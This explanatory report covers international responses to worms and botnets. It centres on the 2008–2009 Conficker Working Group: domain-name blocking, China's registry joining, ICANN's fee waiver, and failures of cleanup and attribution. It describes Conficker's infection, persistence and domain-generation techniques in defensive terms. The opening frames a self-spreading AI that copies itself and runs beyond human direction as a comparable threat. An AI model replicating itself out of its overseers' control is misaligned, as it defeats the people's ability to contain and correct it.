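# How rival states have responded to worms and botnets, from Conficker and WannaCry to a self-spreading AI

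## What worms and botnets are, and who has the means to stop them

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without anyone running it. The IADC Lexicon's *Worm* reproduces the definition in the US government's security glossary, which calls it a "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained program". A virus attaches itself to a file and spreads when people pass the file on. A worm does not depend on people sharing files, and according to IEEE, the engineers' association, a single released copy can infect thousands of machines within minutes under the right conditions.

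A botnet is a set of computers infected with a malicious program that lets someone else control them, usually without their owners' knowledge. Botnets can start with worms, viruses, or plain break-ins. Their controllers use them to steal money and passwords, send spam, and flood websites with traffic until the sites fail.

Worms and botnets often infect machines in many countries at once, including countries that distrust each other. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers around the world. In 2017, the WannaCry worm locked people's files in Russia and China as well as in the West, until a researcher registered a domain name that the program checked before acting (its kill-switch domain). Government and company responses to these two worms and their successors are among the few precedents for a newer worry, an AI system that copies itself to new computers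 and keeps running there without human direction.

### One infection from start to finish

In late 2008, the part of Windows that shares files and printers with other machines had a flaw. Microsoft published a security bulletin about it on 23 October, along with a patch, which is corrected software that fixes the flaw. An office computer was still vulnerable if nobody had installed the patch.

*Know Your Enemy* (Leder and Werner, 2009) analyses Conficker and describes how it can infect a computer without anyone clicking on anything. An infected machine connects to the computer and sends it a file path. Windows has a routine that simplifies such paths, so that `aaa\bbb\..\ccc` becomes `aaa\ccc`. A specially built path makes the routine step back past the start of the memory set aside for the path, which lets the sender choose which instructions the computer runs. Those instructions download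 a copy of the worm.

The copy installs itself as a Windows service, so it restarts after every reboot. It alters the faulty routine in memory, which shuts out other malware. It also turns off Windows' automatic updates and security tools, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a security technologist at ICANN, which coordinates internet names. From then on the office computer attacks other machines in the same way and checks for orders. Each day, code called a domain generation algorithm calculates a fresh list of internet names. The infected computer looks them up and tries to download a file from any that responds. The computer behind such a name is called a control server. The worm's creators can calculate the same list, so they need to register only one name on it.

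Defenders can break this chain in several places, with different effects. The patch keeps the worm out but does not remove a copy already inside. Removing the copy without patching leaves the machine vulnerable, and Leder and Werner mention organisations whose cleaned machines caught Conficker again. IEEE's *Computer worms* ranks patching as the main prevention, because worms mostly exploit known flaws that already have a fix.

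Defenders can also register one of the day's names first and point it at a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives and records the traffic meant for the controller. When the office computer contacts the sinkhole, its address is logged and it receives no orders. But the computer is still infected and keeps attacking neighbouring computers. Conficker's opponents could not use the connection to send a removal program, because the worm discarded any file without a cryptographic signature that only its creators could produce.

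### Who can block a name, and under whose law

Networks forward traffic by numerical address, so internet names must be translated into addresses. To reach example.org, a computer queries a resolver, a lookup server usually run by its internet provider. The resolver queries the registry, the organisation that manages all names under one ending, such as .org, to find which servers hold the address for that name. It then gets the address from those servers and returns it to the computer.

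A provider that blocks the name on its resolver protects only its own customers. If the registry removes the name from its list, the lookup fails everywhere once stored copies of the old answer expire. Under many domain endings, customers buy names from retailers called registrars, which can also suspend the names they have sold.

ICANN has less power here than its position suggests. It signs contracts with the registries of general endings such as .com and .org, and amendments of April 2024 require those registries and their registrars to act promptly on good evidence that a name serves a botnet or spreads malware. ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations* adds that the registry may be the best party to deal with botnets that generate their own names, since those names are spread across many registrars. According to the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2026), these contracts do not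 bind the operators of country-code domains, the endings assigned to a country or territory, and those operators often keep close ties with their governments. ICANN can ask the .cn registry to block a name, but it cannot require this by contract.

| Who | What they can do | Whose law they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of a general ending | Refuse, suspend or redirect any name under that ending, with worldwide effect | The country where it has its seat (the United States for .com and .org), plus its ICANN contract |
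| Country-code registry | The same, under its own ending | Its own country's |
| Registrar | Suspend names it has sold | Its own country's |
| ICANN | Pass on warnings, enforce or waive contract terms | The United States |
| Network operator | Block names and addresses for its customers; match an infected address to a customer | The country where it operates |
| Software maker | Publish patches and removal tools | Its home country (the United States for Windows) |
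| National response team | Warn, analyse, pass infection data to network operators | Its own government |
| Courts and police | Order blocks, seize names and servers, arrest people | Their own country's, and their powers mostly stop at its border |
| Owner of the machine | Install the patch, remove the malicious program | Local law |

China and Russia do not control much of what is needed to stop a worm or botnet. American companies run .com and write the patches for Windows, and American police can seize domain names that have American registries. The United States, in turn, does not control .cn or .ru, or the network operators and computer owners in China and Russia.

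Chinese authorities can still act despite those gaps. The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Internet Domain Name Management Rules* (2017) require anyone running a registry in the country to hold a state licence. Registries and registrars must stop resolving a name used for unlawful acts when the telecoms authorities demand it, and must follow those authorities' orders in an emergency. The rules also forbid providers of domain lookups from altering the answers without authorisation, so a sinkhole under .cn probably needs official consent.

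Russia's routine is faster still. Authorised organisations, including the state's own incident centre, report malicious domain names to registrars. The Coordination Center for TLD .RU/.РФ counted 62,168 such requests in 2025, which led to 60,788 blocked names, 65 percent of them processed within twelve hours (*Russian domain zones in 2025*). Most requests concerned phishing sites, which trick people out of passwords, but the organisations can also report names used to control botnets, according to the registry's notice *Positive Technologies joins the ranks of authorized organizations*. Russian registrars cannot suspend names under foreign endings, and for those the Coordination Center points to filtering equipment on Russian networks.

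Despite all this, botnets still use .ru domains. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, counted a 3,741 percent rise in .ru domains hosting botnet control servers in the second half of 2025. A percentage that large usually means the starting figure was low, but the rise does show how readily botnet controllers use a domain ending that Western police have no power over.

Suspending domain names, which can disrupt a botnet, can also take a newspaper offline. In December 2025 the registrar Reg.ru cut off moscowtimes.ru after a complaint from the state communications regulator, as The Moscow Times reported in *Roskomnadzor Seizes Domains Including moscowtimes.ru Without Court Order* (2025). ARTICLE 19 documents similar suspensions of critical sites in India and Nicaragua. It objects to the practice in general because suspending a name takes down everything that depends on it,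 lawful or not. Some European countries have been more reluctant to use registries this way. A Danish court called the registry a last resort against illegal content, and Norway's Supreme Court found that the country's registry has no mandate to judge what is illegal.

That caution causes delays, which matter when a worm uses new domain names every day. During the Conficker response, some country-code registries refused to block anything without a court order, and Piscitello warned that waiting even one day for the paperwork could hamper the defence. A rival government that tightly controls its registry may therefore act faster than a friendly one with independent courts, if it wants to help.

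### Containment, cleanup, and going after the author

Stopping a worm or botnet involves three jobs that people often confuse. Containment means stopping the code from spreading or receiving orders, though infected machines may stay infected. Cleanup means removing the code from those machines and closing the flaw it used. Attribution is a finding, public or private, about who made or released the code, which may lead to punishment.

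The botnet Sality, which had been running since at least 2003, shows how much the three can differ. Its machines passed orders directly to one another, so defenders had no single control server to replace. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike, working with American and European police, added false entries to the infected machines' contact lists. This successfully contained the botnet. More than 15,000 machines lost contact with the network and its operator, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

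The cleanup had only begun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, was working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines and tell their owners. Police announced no arrests and named no one as the author. CrowdStrike places the operators in Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, and the Justice Department does not list Russia among the countries it credits with helping.

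In March 2026, American agents disrupted the control servers of four botnets of hijacked routers and cameras, while police in Canada and Germany moved against individuals who ran them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets*. The botnets had infected more than three million devices, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Allied police could reach the suspects, though the technical work was not necessarily easier than in other operations.

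Differences in what each job requires of a government explain much of this. Blocking a domain name at home requires very little. The registry loses a fee and some staff time, and has to check that the name does not belong to a real customer. The government does not have to admit foreign officials or reveal secrets, and it can present the block as its own decision.

Cleanup requires more, because responders need to know who is infected. *Collaborative Response to Emerging Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Exposed Edge Devices* (Kijewski, 2025) describes how Shadowserver's sinkholes log the addresses of devices infected with over 400 families of malware. The foundation sorts this data by country and sends it free to 201 national response teams. So a foreign organisation, with its data centre in California, often knows the addresses of a country's infected machines before that country's government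 does. It doesn't know who owns each machine, which the local internet provider does, or what the machine was doing in, say, a ministry. A government that cooperates fully on cleanup supplies this information, and so reveals its weaknesses to outsiders.

Governments have reason to be wary of sharing data on infected machines. In 2014 Dawn's *NSA hijacked criminal botnets to install spyware* reported that, according to a leaked slide, the US National Security Agency had taken over more than 140,000 botnet computers since August 2007 to install its own spyware. Malware often disables a machine's defences, so a list of infected machines is also a list of easy targets. The danger varies. Conficker, for example, checked signatures and would have rejected false orders. But an official deciding whether to share data can seldom be sure how great the danger is.

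Police sometimes remove malware from infected machines without going through the owners. On 12 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had removed the malware Gootloader from more than 100 servers, in a statement collected in the Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*. Allies may accept this kind of help from each other, but it is hard to imagine the United States and either China or Russia welcoming each other's police onto their servers.

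Naming and punishing the person behind a worm or botnet requires the most from rival states. Many states refuse on principle to hand over a citizen to a rival's courts, and some criminals are useful to the state that shelters them. The accusing state also takes a risk, since a convincing accusation may reveal how its spies got their information. If the person works for a government, that government can't hand them over without admitting its own involvement.

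### Why shared harm does not settle the matter

A worm like Conficker can infect computers that lack the patch for the flaw it exploits, whether they are in Shanghai or Chicago. A government that releases such a worm, or tolerates its author, may find it in its own country's hospitals a week later. Rival states therefore have an unusually clear common interest in stopping these worms.

States share an interest in stopping worms and botnets, but some have more at stake than others. Countries differ in how many of their machines lack patches and in how much damage an outage does to them. A worm's author can also exempt chosen targets. Later versions of Conficker avoided a list of addresses belonging to security companies, and an author could use the same technique to spare one country's networks. A state that wrote the code may have accepted some damage at home in exchange for a weapon, or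 may have a fix that others lack. A state that did not write it may still prefer to watch a botnet inside a rival's networks rather than help shut it down.

Blocking domain names, cleaning up infected machines and punishing those responsible also differ in how much states gain by cooperating. Blocking works only if nearly every registry joins, since the controller can get back in through a single willing one. Each hold-out's cooperation is therefore valuable, and the others have a strong reason to ask for it. Cleanup mostly benefits the country that does it, and each cleaned machine helps, so a government can do much of it without trusting anyone else. Punishment may bring no shared benefit, because an accusation helps one side at the other's expense.

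If this reasoning is right, rival states should contain outbreaks fairly often, clean up infected machines inconsistently and almost never punish those responsible. We can check this against the record from Conficker onwards, but it is harder to know whether the same pattern would hold for a self-spreading AI. Blocking a few domain names might not be enough to contain one, and a rival might want a copy of the code for itself.

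## The Conficker worm and the blocking of its domains, 2008 to 2010

Microsoft usually releases security patches on the second Tuesday of the month, but it released the patch for the Windows file-sharing flaw outside that schedule, on 23 October 2008, because attackers already had working code to exploit the flaw. Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling an exploit kit for $37.80, according to *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009), a study from the American research institute SRI International.

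Conficker appeared four weeks later. *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* (Aben, 2009) recorded its arrival on a large block of almost unused internet addresses, where most incoming traffic comes from programs searching for computers to attack. Before 21 November, at most 3,222 addresses an hour had probed for the flawed Windows service. By early evening that day, 114,911 an hour were doing so. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, a figure cited in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011).

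That report is one of two main accounts of the defence, both shaped by people who took part in it. The Rendon Group, an American communications consultancy, wrote it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group, the volunteer coalition that fought the worm, and they then corrected the draft. None of the 15 worked for a national registry such as China's. The other account is ICANN's own review, by Piscitello, who invited outside comments but sought no formal endorsement. He writes that nobody kept a systematic log during the response, which made it hard to reconstruct. Both accounts describe mistakes openly. They are weaker evidence on whether the blocking prevented an attack, because most of the people judging that had taken part in the blocking.

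### Predicting the names

The first version of the worm, Conficker A, generated 250 domain names a day under .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. Every infected machine had to produce the same list as the worm's author, so each one started from the date. It contacted a large website such as Google or Baidu, read the date from the reply, and combined it with fixed constants to get a starting number. The machine fed this number to a pseudo-random number generator, whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting number. That output determined the length, letters and ending of each of the 250 names.

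Researchers caught copies of the worm on honeypots, computers deliberately left open to attack. They stripped away two layers of packing that disguised the code, worked out the procedure it used to generate domain names, and wrote their own version. They could then enter any future date and get that day's names.

The copy had to be exact, though, because a single wrong bit changed the names that followed. Leder and Werner found that one of their rebuilt versions went wrong after a few hundred steps because its logarithm function rounded slightly differently from the one in Windows.

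Researchers still lacked the author's signature, so they could not take over the botnet, but they could get to the names first.

### What Srizbi had taught the defenders

A security company had just tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, and failed. Srizbi consisted of more than 500,000 computers and sent up to 40 percent of the world's spam, according to iTnews' *Spam levels to rise as Srizbi botnet returns*. On 11 November 2008, internet providers cut off McColo, the company that hosted most of Srizbi's control servers (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009, *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*).

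When computers infected with Srizbi could not reach McColo, they generated new domain names on a three-day cycle and looked for a control server at them. The security company FireEye worked out the algorithm and registered several hundred of the names, according to the blog post *A botnet with a contingency plan*.

This worked for about two weeks. According to Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented*, FireEye then decided it could not keep paying, and the controllers registered the next domain names, pointed them to servers in Estonia and began sending updates. Keizer's *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (2008) dates the botnet's return to late on 25 November. Machines infected with Conficker began looking up that worm's own domain names the next day.

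The technique worked, but FireEye was paying retail prices for domain names, with no foreseeable end to the purchases. When it stopped buying them, the infected machines were still checking for commands.

### From one buyer to a working group

The defence against Conficker began with the same weakness. On 29 December 2008 the worm's author released version B, which also spread through USB sticks and by guessing passwords. It had its own daily list of 250 domain names and added the endings .cc, .cn and .ws, so defenders now had to cover 500 names a day. A small company called Support Intelligence was buying them with its own money. Microsoft put the cost at thousands of dollars a day, in an account reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response* (2009).

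Microsoft, Symantec, Kaspersky and the registrar eNom contributed, but their contributions only postponed the problem. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief, and the Shadowserver Foundation set up an email list the same day for the people fighting the worm.

Many of them met on 3 February in Atlanta, during a conference on the security of the domain name system. VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, which together ran all five of the domain endings that Conficker A used, agreed to block the names themselves, so nobody had to buy them from a retailer any more. ICANN waived the fee that registries normally owe it for each registered name, which no registry had asked it to do before. China's registry soon agreed to cover the .cn names.

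The daily work went roughly as follows:

1. Analysts generated the coming names and sent each registry its share.
2. The registry either withdrew a name from sale or registered it and pointed it at one of the group's six sinkholes. Withdrawing it was enough to keep the author out, but only a sinkhole showed which machines were infected.
3. Volunteers checked each day's names again before the worm was due to use them.
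4. If somebody already owned a name, the group had to find out whether the owner was legitimate.

The last step required the most judgement. One of the domain names Conficker B generated for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and a security firm warned that millions of infected computers might overload the airline's website. Southwest redirected the traffic to a sinkhole. According to the Rendon Group, the working group took a few legitimate sites offline by mistake but restored them quickly.

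A second defence worked without the registries. The Russian company Kaspersky and OpenDNS, an American resolver service, calculated a year's worth of the worm's domain names and redirected them to the sinkholes for anyone using OpenDNS. This protected those users even when the worm's author had registered a name first.

The group announced itself on 12 February 2009, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. By that day the group held every domain name that Conficker would generate over the next ten days. It had grown from nine people on an email list to more than 30 organisations, and by late March the list had at least 300 people on it. Some members worried that the worm's author was among them. In mid-March the group split into teams for malware analysis, domain names, sinkhole data, cleanup and publicity, with about a dozen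 people making the main decisions.

The group stored its sensitive sinkhole data at Georgia Tech, a university that rival security companies accepted as neutral. China retained the data that its own sinkhole collected.

Nobody in the group could "force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", as one member told the Rendon Group. Most members had other jobs, and the group had no central budget. Governments played a small part, even in the United States, whose national response team joined the email list only in mid-March. Another member described Washington's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", which is a little unfair, since the American government paid for SRI's analysis of the worm. Several members thought Washington's distance was useful, because a leading role for it would have politicised cooperation with other countries.

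### The author's answer

Four days after the announcement, researchers found a modified version of Conficker B, which the Working Group called B++. It let another computer send an infected machine the address of a new program directly, without using any of the daily domain names. The program still had to carry the worm author's signature. Porras and colleagues thought the change might be a response to the blocking, but acknowledged that the author may just have wanted a more efficient way to send updates.

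A much bigger change followed within weeks. Microsoft and the Working Group used different labels for the versions from this point on, so "Conficker C" can mean either of two programs.

| Working Group's label | Microsoft's label | First seen | Names a day | Endings | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Spread through the Windows flaw |
| B | B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8, including .cn | Also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
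| B++ | C | 16 February 2009 | 250 | 8 | Could receive programs directly from other computers |
| C | D | Late February or early March 2009 | 50,000 from 1 April | About 110 | Infected machines passed updates to one another |
| E | E | 7 or 8 April 2009 | None of its own | None | Installed spam software and fake antivirus software |

Conficker C did not spread by itself. Symantec's *The Downadup Codex* (2009) describes it as more of an update than a new worm, since it turned up on machines that already had Conficker. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 top-level domains, most of them belonging to countries. The names were shorter, at four to nine letters, so 150 to 200 a day were already registered, and each of these had to be checked.

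### How much one missed name matters

A machine infected with Conficker A tries every name on its daily list every three hours, and one infected with Conficker B does so every two hours. Blocking 249 of B's 250 daily names is therefore hardly better than blocking none, because if the worm's author holds the remaining name, every machine with B that is online long enough will find it.

C works differently. Each machine picks its own 500 names at random from the 50,000 and tries them once a day. The chance that it picks any particular name is 500 / 50,000, or 1 percent, so one name in the author's hands reaches about 1 percent of the machines that day. If the author holds *k* names, the chance that a machine misses all of them is about 0.99^*k*, and the share that the author reaches is

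1 − 0.99^*k*

Ten domain names reach 9.6 percent of the machines, and 100 reach 63 percent. These figures are slightly too high for computers that people switch off early, because C takes about six hours to try all 500 names. It waits 40 to 50 seconds between attempts, according to Leder and Werner.

A single mistake by the defenders now exposes only 1 percent of the botnet, but the machines select new names every day. An author with just one working name a day would reach half of them in about ten weeks. With a million machines, the first day would yield 10,000, which is plenty for sending spam.

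The defenders depended heavily on each registry. C chose endings at random, so each ending had an average of about 455 of the day's names. If one registry refused to help, the worm's author could reach 99 percent of the machines through that registry alone by buying all 455. With B, a refusal by China would have left about 31 .cn names unblocked each day, and the author could have reached every machine through any one of them. The defenders had to block nearly all the names in both cases, but C raised the number of organisations that had to agree from a handful to more than a hundred.

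C could also receive files without using domain names. Its machines searched the internet for one another, and whenever two connected, they compared the version numbers of the files they held. The machine with the newer file sent it to the other, which checked the signature and could run it. The worm's author only had to give a file to a few machines for it to spread to the rest. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) concludes that defenders had no equivalent of domain blocking to stop files spreading this way. It also reports that C used its daily domain names only if the peer-to-peer system failed to start or had no file to share.

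Some members of the Working Group suspected that the 50,000 names were a distraction, meant to exhaust the people blocking them, but the names may have been a backup. The worm's author could generate 200 times as many names by changing a few lines of code, while the defenders had less than a month to persuade registries around the world to help. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at registries does not scale.

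### What the blocking achieved

The worst failure came in March 2009, before C's long list of domain names was in use. The group failed to register some of B's names, mostly because of human errors in preparing the lists, and the worm's author used them to upgrade machines from B to C. The Rendon Group's report lists two missed names in one place, dated 10 and 17 March, and three in another. A third would fit with its remark that some machines had already upgraded on 5 March.

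Nearly a million computers moved to C. "We've lost the battle from a/b to c", one member wrote to the group on 19 March.

That assessment was too pessimistic. Porras and colleagues later described the upgrade as incomplete and knew of no machine that had moved from Conficker A to C. The worm's author could in principle have reached every machine infected with Conficker B through an unblocked domain, but may have held the domains too briefly, or many machines may have been off. The blocking missed some domains, but it kept much of the botnet out of the author's reach.

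Newspapers and television then built up 1 April as the day Conficker would strike, but nothing happened. The Rendon Group says that the defenders blocked all the domain names that day. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) adds that ICANN had by then secured the cooperation of the registries for all 110 domain endings. Both statements seem overstated, because the Rendon Group also reports that a few registries thought the blocking would break their own countries' rules. The lack of an attack is also poor evidence that every name was blocked, because the worm's code only told machines to start looking for updates from that date, and a sensible author would have waited until fewer people were watching.

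About a week later the author used the peer-to-peer system, which domain blocking did not affect, to send E to machines with C. E installed a spam program called Waledac and software that scared people into paying for fake virus protection. It was programmed to delete itself on 3 May and leave C behind, which led researchers to suspect that the author had rented the machines to another criminal group for a month.

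Releasing version E was the last known action by Conficker's author, whom nobody had publicly identified by the time of the Rendon Group's report. All but one of the Conficker Working Group members who discussed it considered the group at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. Some evidence supports this view, since the author went to considerable trouble to get around the blocking and seems never to have regained control of the machines still running versions A and B. But the report also says the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some members believed a determined author would have found a mistake to exploit. The publicity may have scared the author off as much as the blocking did.

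The members were much harsher about cleanup, which they called an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". The group set up a cleanup team only in the spring, after months of working mostly on domain names. More than seven million systems were still infected in late October 2009, according to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material.

Such totals are rough, because sinkholes count internet addresses, not computers. A home computer may use several addresses in a week, while a whole office may share one. On 25 January 2009, a sinkhole recorded 1.51 million addresses and Aben's own monitoring found 1.27 million, but only about 581,000 appeared in both. The trend is more reliable than the totals. C fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December, while A and B levelled off in the millions. A likely reason is that C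 could not infect new machines to replace those that were cleaned, whereas A and B kept spreading.

Those millions of machines kept looking up names every day, so the registries had to keep blocking those names. Afilias alone had blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year, according to InternetNews.com's *Conficker*. The work also took people away from other threats. One member of the group thought that Zeus, a program for stealing bank passwords, had grown so large partly because everyone was busy with Conficker. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009, but some later told the group they would stop blocking Conficker C's names.

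## How China and a hundred other registries were brought in against Conficker, 2009

The defence against Conficker B could not work without China's cooperation. From 1 January 2009 the worm's daily list of domain names included some under .cn, and the defenders had to cover every name. The registry for Samoa's .ws, another newly added domain, joined the defence early, but the Chinese registry had not offered to join.

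The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) runs .cn and has close ties to the Chinese government. Nobody outside China could order it to act, so the defenders had to ask for its cooperation.

### The request to China

ICANN's staff helped the researchers contact CNNIC, warn it about the worm and invite it to take part. Piscitello places this before the Atlanta meeting of 3 February, while the Rendon Group describes people in Atlanta still wondering how to persuade China to join. Both accounts could be right if an informal warning came before a formal request. According to the Rendon Group, the Chinese side answered quickly "once a local holiday was over". The holiday was probably the Lunar New Year, which fell on 26 January, so the first contact may well have come before Atlanta. By 12 February Microsoft had publicly named CNNIC as a partner.

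The group had put a fair amount of work into the request and expected more difficulty. Once the Chinese authorities decided to help, they could easily shut down every affected .cn name. Some analysts said they even took over names that already had owners, without first finding out who the owners were. Elsewhere, volunteers were researching such cases by hand. China's approach was quicker and left fewer gaps, but it harmed any innocent owner, and the Rendon Group thought most countries could not have done the same without significant protest.

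Krebs (2009) reported in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* that Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, gave ICANN much of the credit for persuading the Chinese to cooperate. Rick Wesson, who ran Support Intelligence, was struck by the sight of "the Chinese cooperating with the Americans on a cyber threat", since American officials mostly described China as the source of such threats.

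The arrangement also lasted. In 2010 the Rendon Group reported that every registry needed to block versions A and B was still taking part, which must include CNNIC. *Secrecy Versus Openness* (Schmidt 2014), a dissertation based partly on interviews with the defenders, describes the blocking as continuing years later, with China running its own sinkholes.

### The dispute over infection data

Those separate sinkholes were part of a dispute. The Rendon Group says only that attempts to share data between China and the United States became a point of conflict.

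Mueller, Schmidt and Kuerbis (2013), in *Internet Security and Networked Governance in International Relations*, explain why the members disagreed about sending China the addresses of its infected machines. To an engineer who wants the machines cleaned, sending the list makes sense. But an intelligence service could also use it, especially if it knew Conficker's weaknesses. A state that had built the botnet as a weapon, or wanted to find targets, would also lose an advantage over its rivals by sharing the list. Some of the experts had signed contracts that prohibited them from sharing such information.

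The concern was realistic. The British defence ministry and the French and German militaries had all suffered infections that became public early in 2009.

*Book Worm* (Baccas, 2011), a review of Mark Bowden's book *Worm*, summarises Bowden's more dramatic version. While the members in Atlanta were discussing a formal approach to China, one of them was already passing data from the group's mailing lists to the Chinese. Others saw this as a betrayal, and the resulting split runs through the rest of the book. The review does not specify what the data was. This matters because a list of infected Chinese addresses would have helped China clean up, whereas the group's internal discussions might have helped the worm's author if they had leaked further.

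Withholding the addresses may have protected less than either side assumed. Machines with Conficker B tried every name on the daily list, so a Chinese sinkhole behind just one .cn name should have received visits from infected computers worldwide, including American ones. The working group's sinkholes behind .com names could likewise record visits from Chinese machines. Each side could therefore collect much of what the other was reluctant to share. The main exception was Conficker A, which never used .cn, so only the working group could watch those machines. This all depends on how China set up its sinkhole, which the Rendon Group does not describe. CNNIC may have just withdrawn many of the names from sale, or recorded only domestic traffic.

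Rival companies accepted Georgia Tech as a neutral home for the group's data, but a Chinese official would have had less reason to see a university in Atlanta as neutral. One member told the Rendon Group that "at some point you have to give information to those you don't trust", because nobody can choose who gets infected.

Companies were wary too. Schmidt found that some infected organisations had set their firewalls to block traffic to the group's known sinkhole addresses, to hide their infections from outsiders. Their machines stayed infected but no longer appeared in the statistics.

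### The fee waiver

For the American-run registries, the problem was their contracts with ICANN. Krebs reports that, besides the fee for each name, the contracts for .com, .net and .org prohibited the registries from setting names aside on their own initiative.

Microsoft had asked Neustar in late January to block Conficker's .biz names. Joffe agreed to help but asked ICANN to waive the fee, arguing that the worm threatened the security of the domain name system. ICANN did so and later extended the waiver to all Conficker names. In Atlanta, ICANN's managers and lawyers also agreed to consider treating the response as a special case under the contracts, initially until 1 April. According to CircleID, its board supported the effort and assigned two employees to help coordinate it.

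Until 2008, a buyer could return a domain name within five days and ICANN would charge nothing. Conficker used each name for only one day, so the defenders could have used this rule to avoid the charge. But speculators were returning more than 99.7 percent of all names registered, and ICANN tightened the rule a few months before the worm appeared. Schmidt's interviewees paid an average of about 60 cents a name. Bowden's estimate, which Baccas repeats, is $100,000 a month for versions A and B together, or almost $7 a name.

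Even at the lower price, registering the 50,000 domain names that Conficker C generated each day would have cost about $11 million a year. Volunteers could not have paid that, so they needed registries to block the names for free.

Members of the working group thought the waiver was a key part of their success. It removed an obstacle for a few companies that already wanted to help, and it let ICANN approach other registries after making a concession of its own. But it could not cover the costs of the country registries, which had to give up their own fees and pay staff to investigate names that already had owners.

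ICANN later turned the exception into a standing procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request, which lets registries of generic top-level domains ask for relief from their contracts in an emergency. An unnamed security expert quoted by Piscitello doubted that the next time would be as easy: "In the first example of breaking the rules, you're given some leeway". The expert expected critics to seize on any mistake after that.

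### A hundred registries in three weeks

When researchers worked out that Conficker C would use about 110 domain endings from 1 April, the group had less than three weeks to bring in the remaining registries. ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency response with all the country registries, and its contracts did not bind them. One of Schmidt's interviewees called this stage "a step into a minefield for ICANN".

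The first difficulty was finding the right people, because some of the contact details in ICANN's records were wrong and others led to employees who had no authority to act. ICANN's staff and regional representatives sent each registry a list of the names it would have to block, and asked the registries' international associations to spread the warning. The working group supplied a briefing, which members called the "go pack", that explained the threat, why the registries had to act together and what each should do. There were a few shortcuts, such as working with Afilias, which was already blocking names under .info and also managed the domains of about a dozen countries, including India, Honduras and Belize.

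Some registries had large technical staffs, while others were a part-time job for someone at a university or in a government office. Experts told Schmidt that a well-protected registry needed a budget of at least a million dollars a year, and many smaller countries ran theirs on less. Not all registries had time to write software to feed the group's long lists into their systems.

Legal objections were harder to resolve than technical ones. Some registries wanted to check their domestic regulations first. Others said they needed a court order before they could block a name that somebody already owned. One accused ICANN of "threatening" it. The Rendon Group calls this "certainly a misunderstanding", but it did not interview the registry. ICANN administers the master list of internet endings, and a country's names stop working if its ending is removed from that list. A registry might easily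 have read an urgent request from ICANN as an order.

The Rendon Group concludes that the "vast majority" cooperated. A survey by CENTR, the association of European country registries, suggests a more mixed picture. Its general manager presented the results in June 2009:

| What the surveyed registries did or reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Got information about Conficker from ICANN | 61% |
| Set up monitoring tools | 46% |
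| Blocked the names, or registered them for researchers | 32% |
| Made extra checks on registrations of listed names | 25% |
| Worked with their national response team | 21% |
| Worked with national police | 7% |

*Conficker Survey* (Van Roste, 2009) does not give the number of respondents, but these percentages all fit a sample of 28. If there were 28, only nine registries had blocked anything. Some of the others may have run domain endings that Conficker did not use. The Rendon Group may also have counted registries that watched the names without blocking them, or that did less than they had promised. Either way, registries generally agreed that the worm was a problem, but this did not mean that a registry would act on its list.

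A few registries' refusals did real damage to the defence against Conficker C, since the worm's author could reach almost every infected machine through a single unblocked top-level domain. With that gap open, each remaining registry had less reason to keep doing its share of the blocking. In November 2009 Microsoft reported that the Conficker Working Group was still sending 110 registries updated lists of domain names every month, several months ahead of time, and automatically checking whether each name was blocked. The registries that dropped out complained about the staff time spent blocking names and investigating owners, and some still doubted that their countries' laws allowed it. The Rendon Group considered their departure mostly a symbolic loss.

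### The American government's small part

Joffe spent a week in Washington trying to interest the government in Conficker. According to Baccas, he presented the problem to many agencies, annoyed some people at the national response team, and left disillusioned. President Obama cited the government's "disorganized response to Conficker" in a speech that May. Members of the group took this as criticism of the federal agencies, not themselves.

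American officials knew about the group's work. An FBI representative attended the Atlanta meeting, and several researchers kept friends at the FBI, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies informed without telling the rest of the group. Most members who discussed the exchange said they got nothing back. Some were angry to learn that officials had copied their research word for word into classified briefings without crediting them. Police from several countries also joined the mailing lists to follow events but were unable or unwilling to contribute formally.

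Members disagreed about whether the government should have done more. One told the Rendon Group that fighting such worms was not really the government's job, while another thought it was exactly the sort of work a government should do. Several wanted the government to support groups like theirs without leading them. Schmidt reports that some members considered asking the National Security Agency to help break the encryption that protected the worm's communications, but the idea was not popular.

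The members' worry that American leadership would politicise cooperation with other countries is plausible. CNNIC could treat a request through ICANN as a technical matter between registries. A request from the State Department would probably have gone to diplomats, who might have wondered what the United States would ask for next. But nobody tried the official route with China, so we can't tell whether it would have failed.

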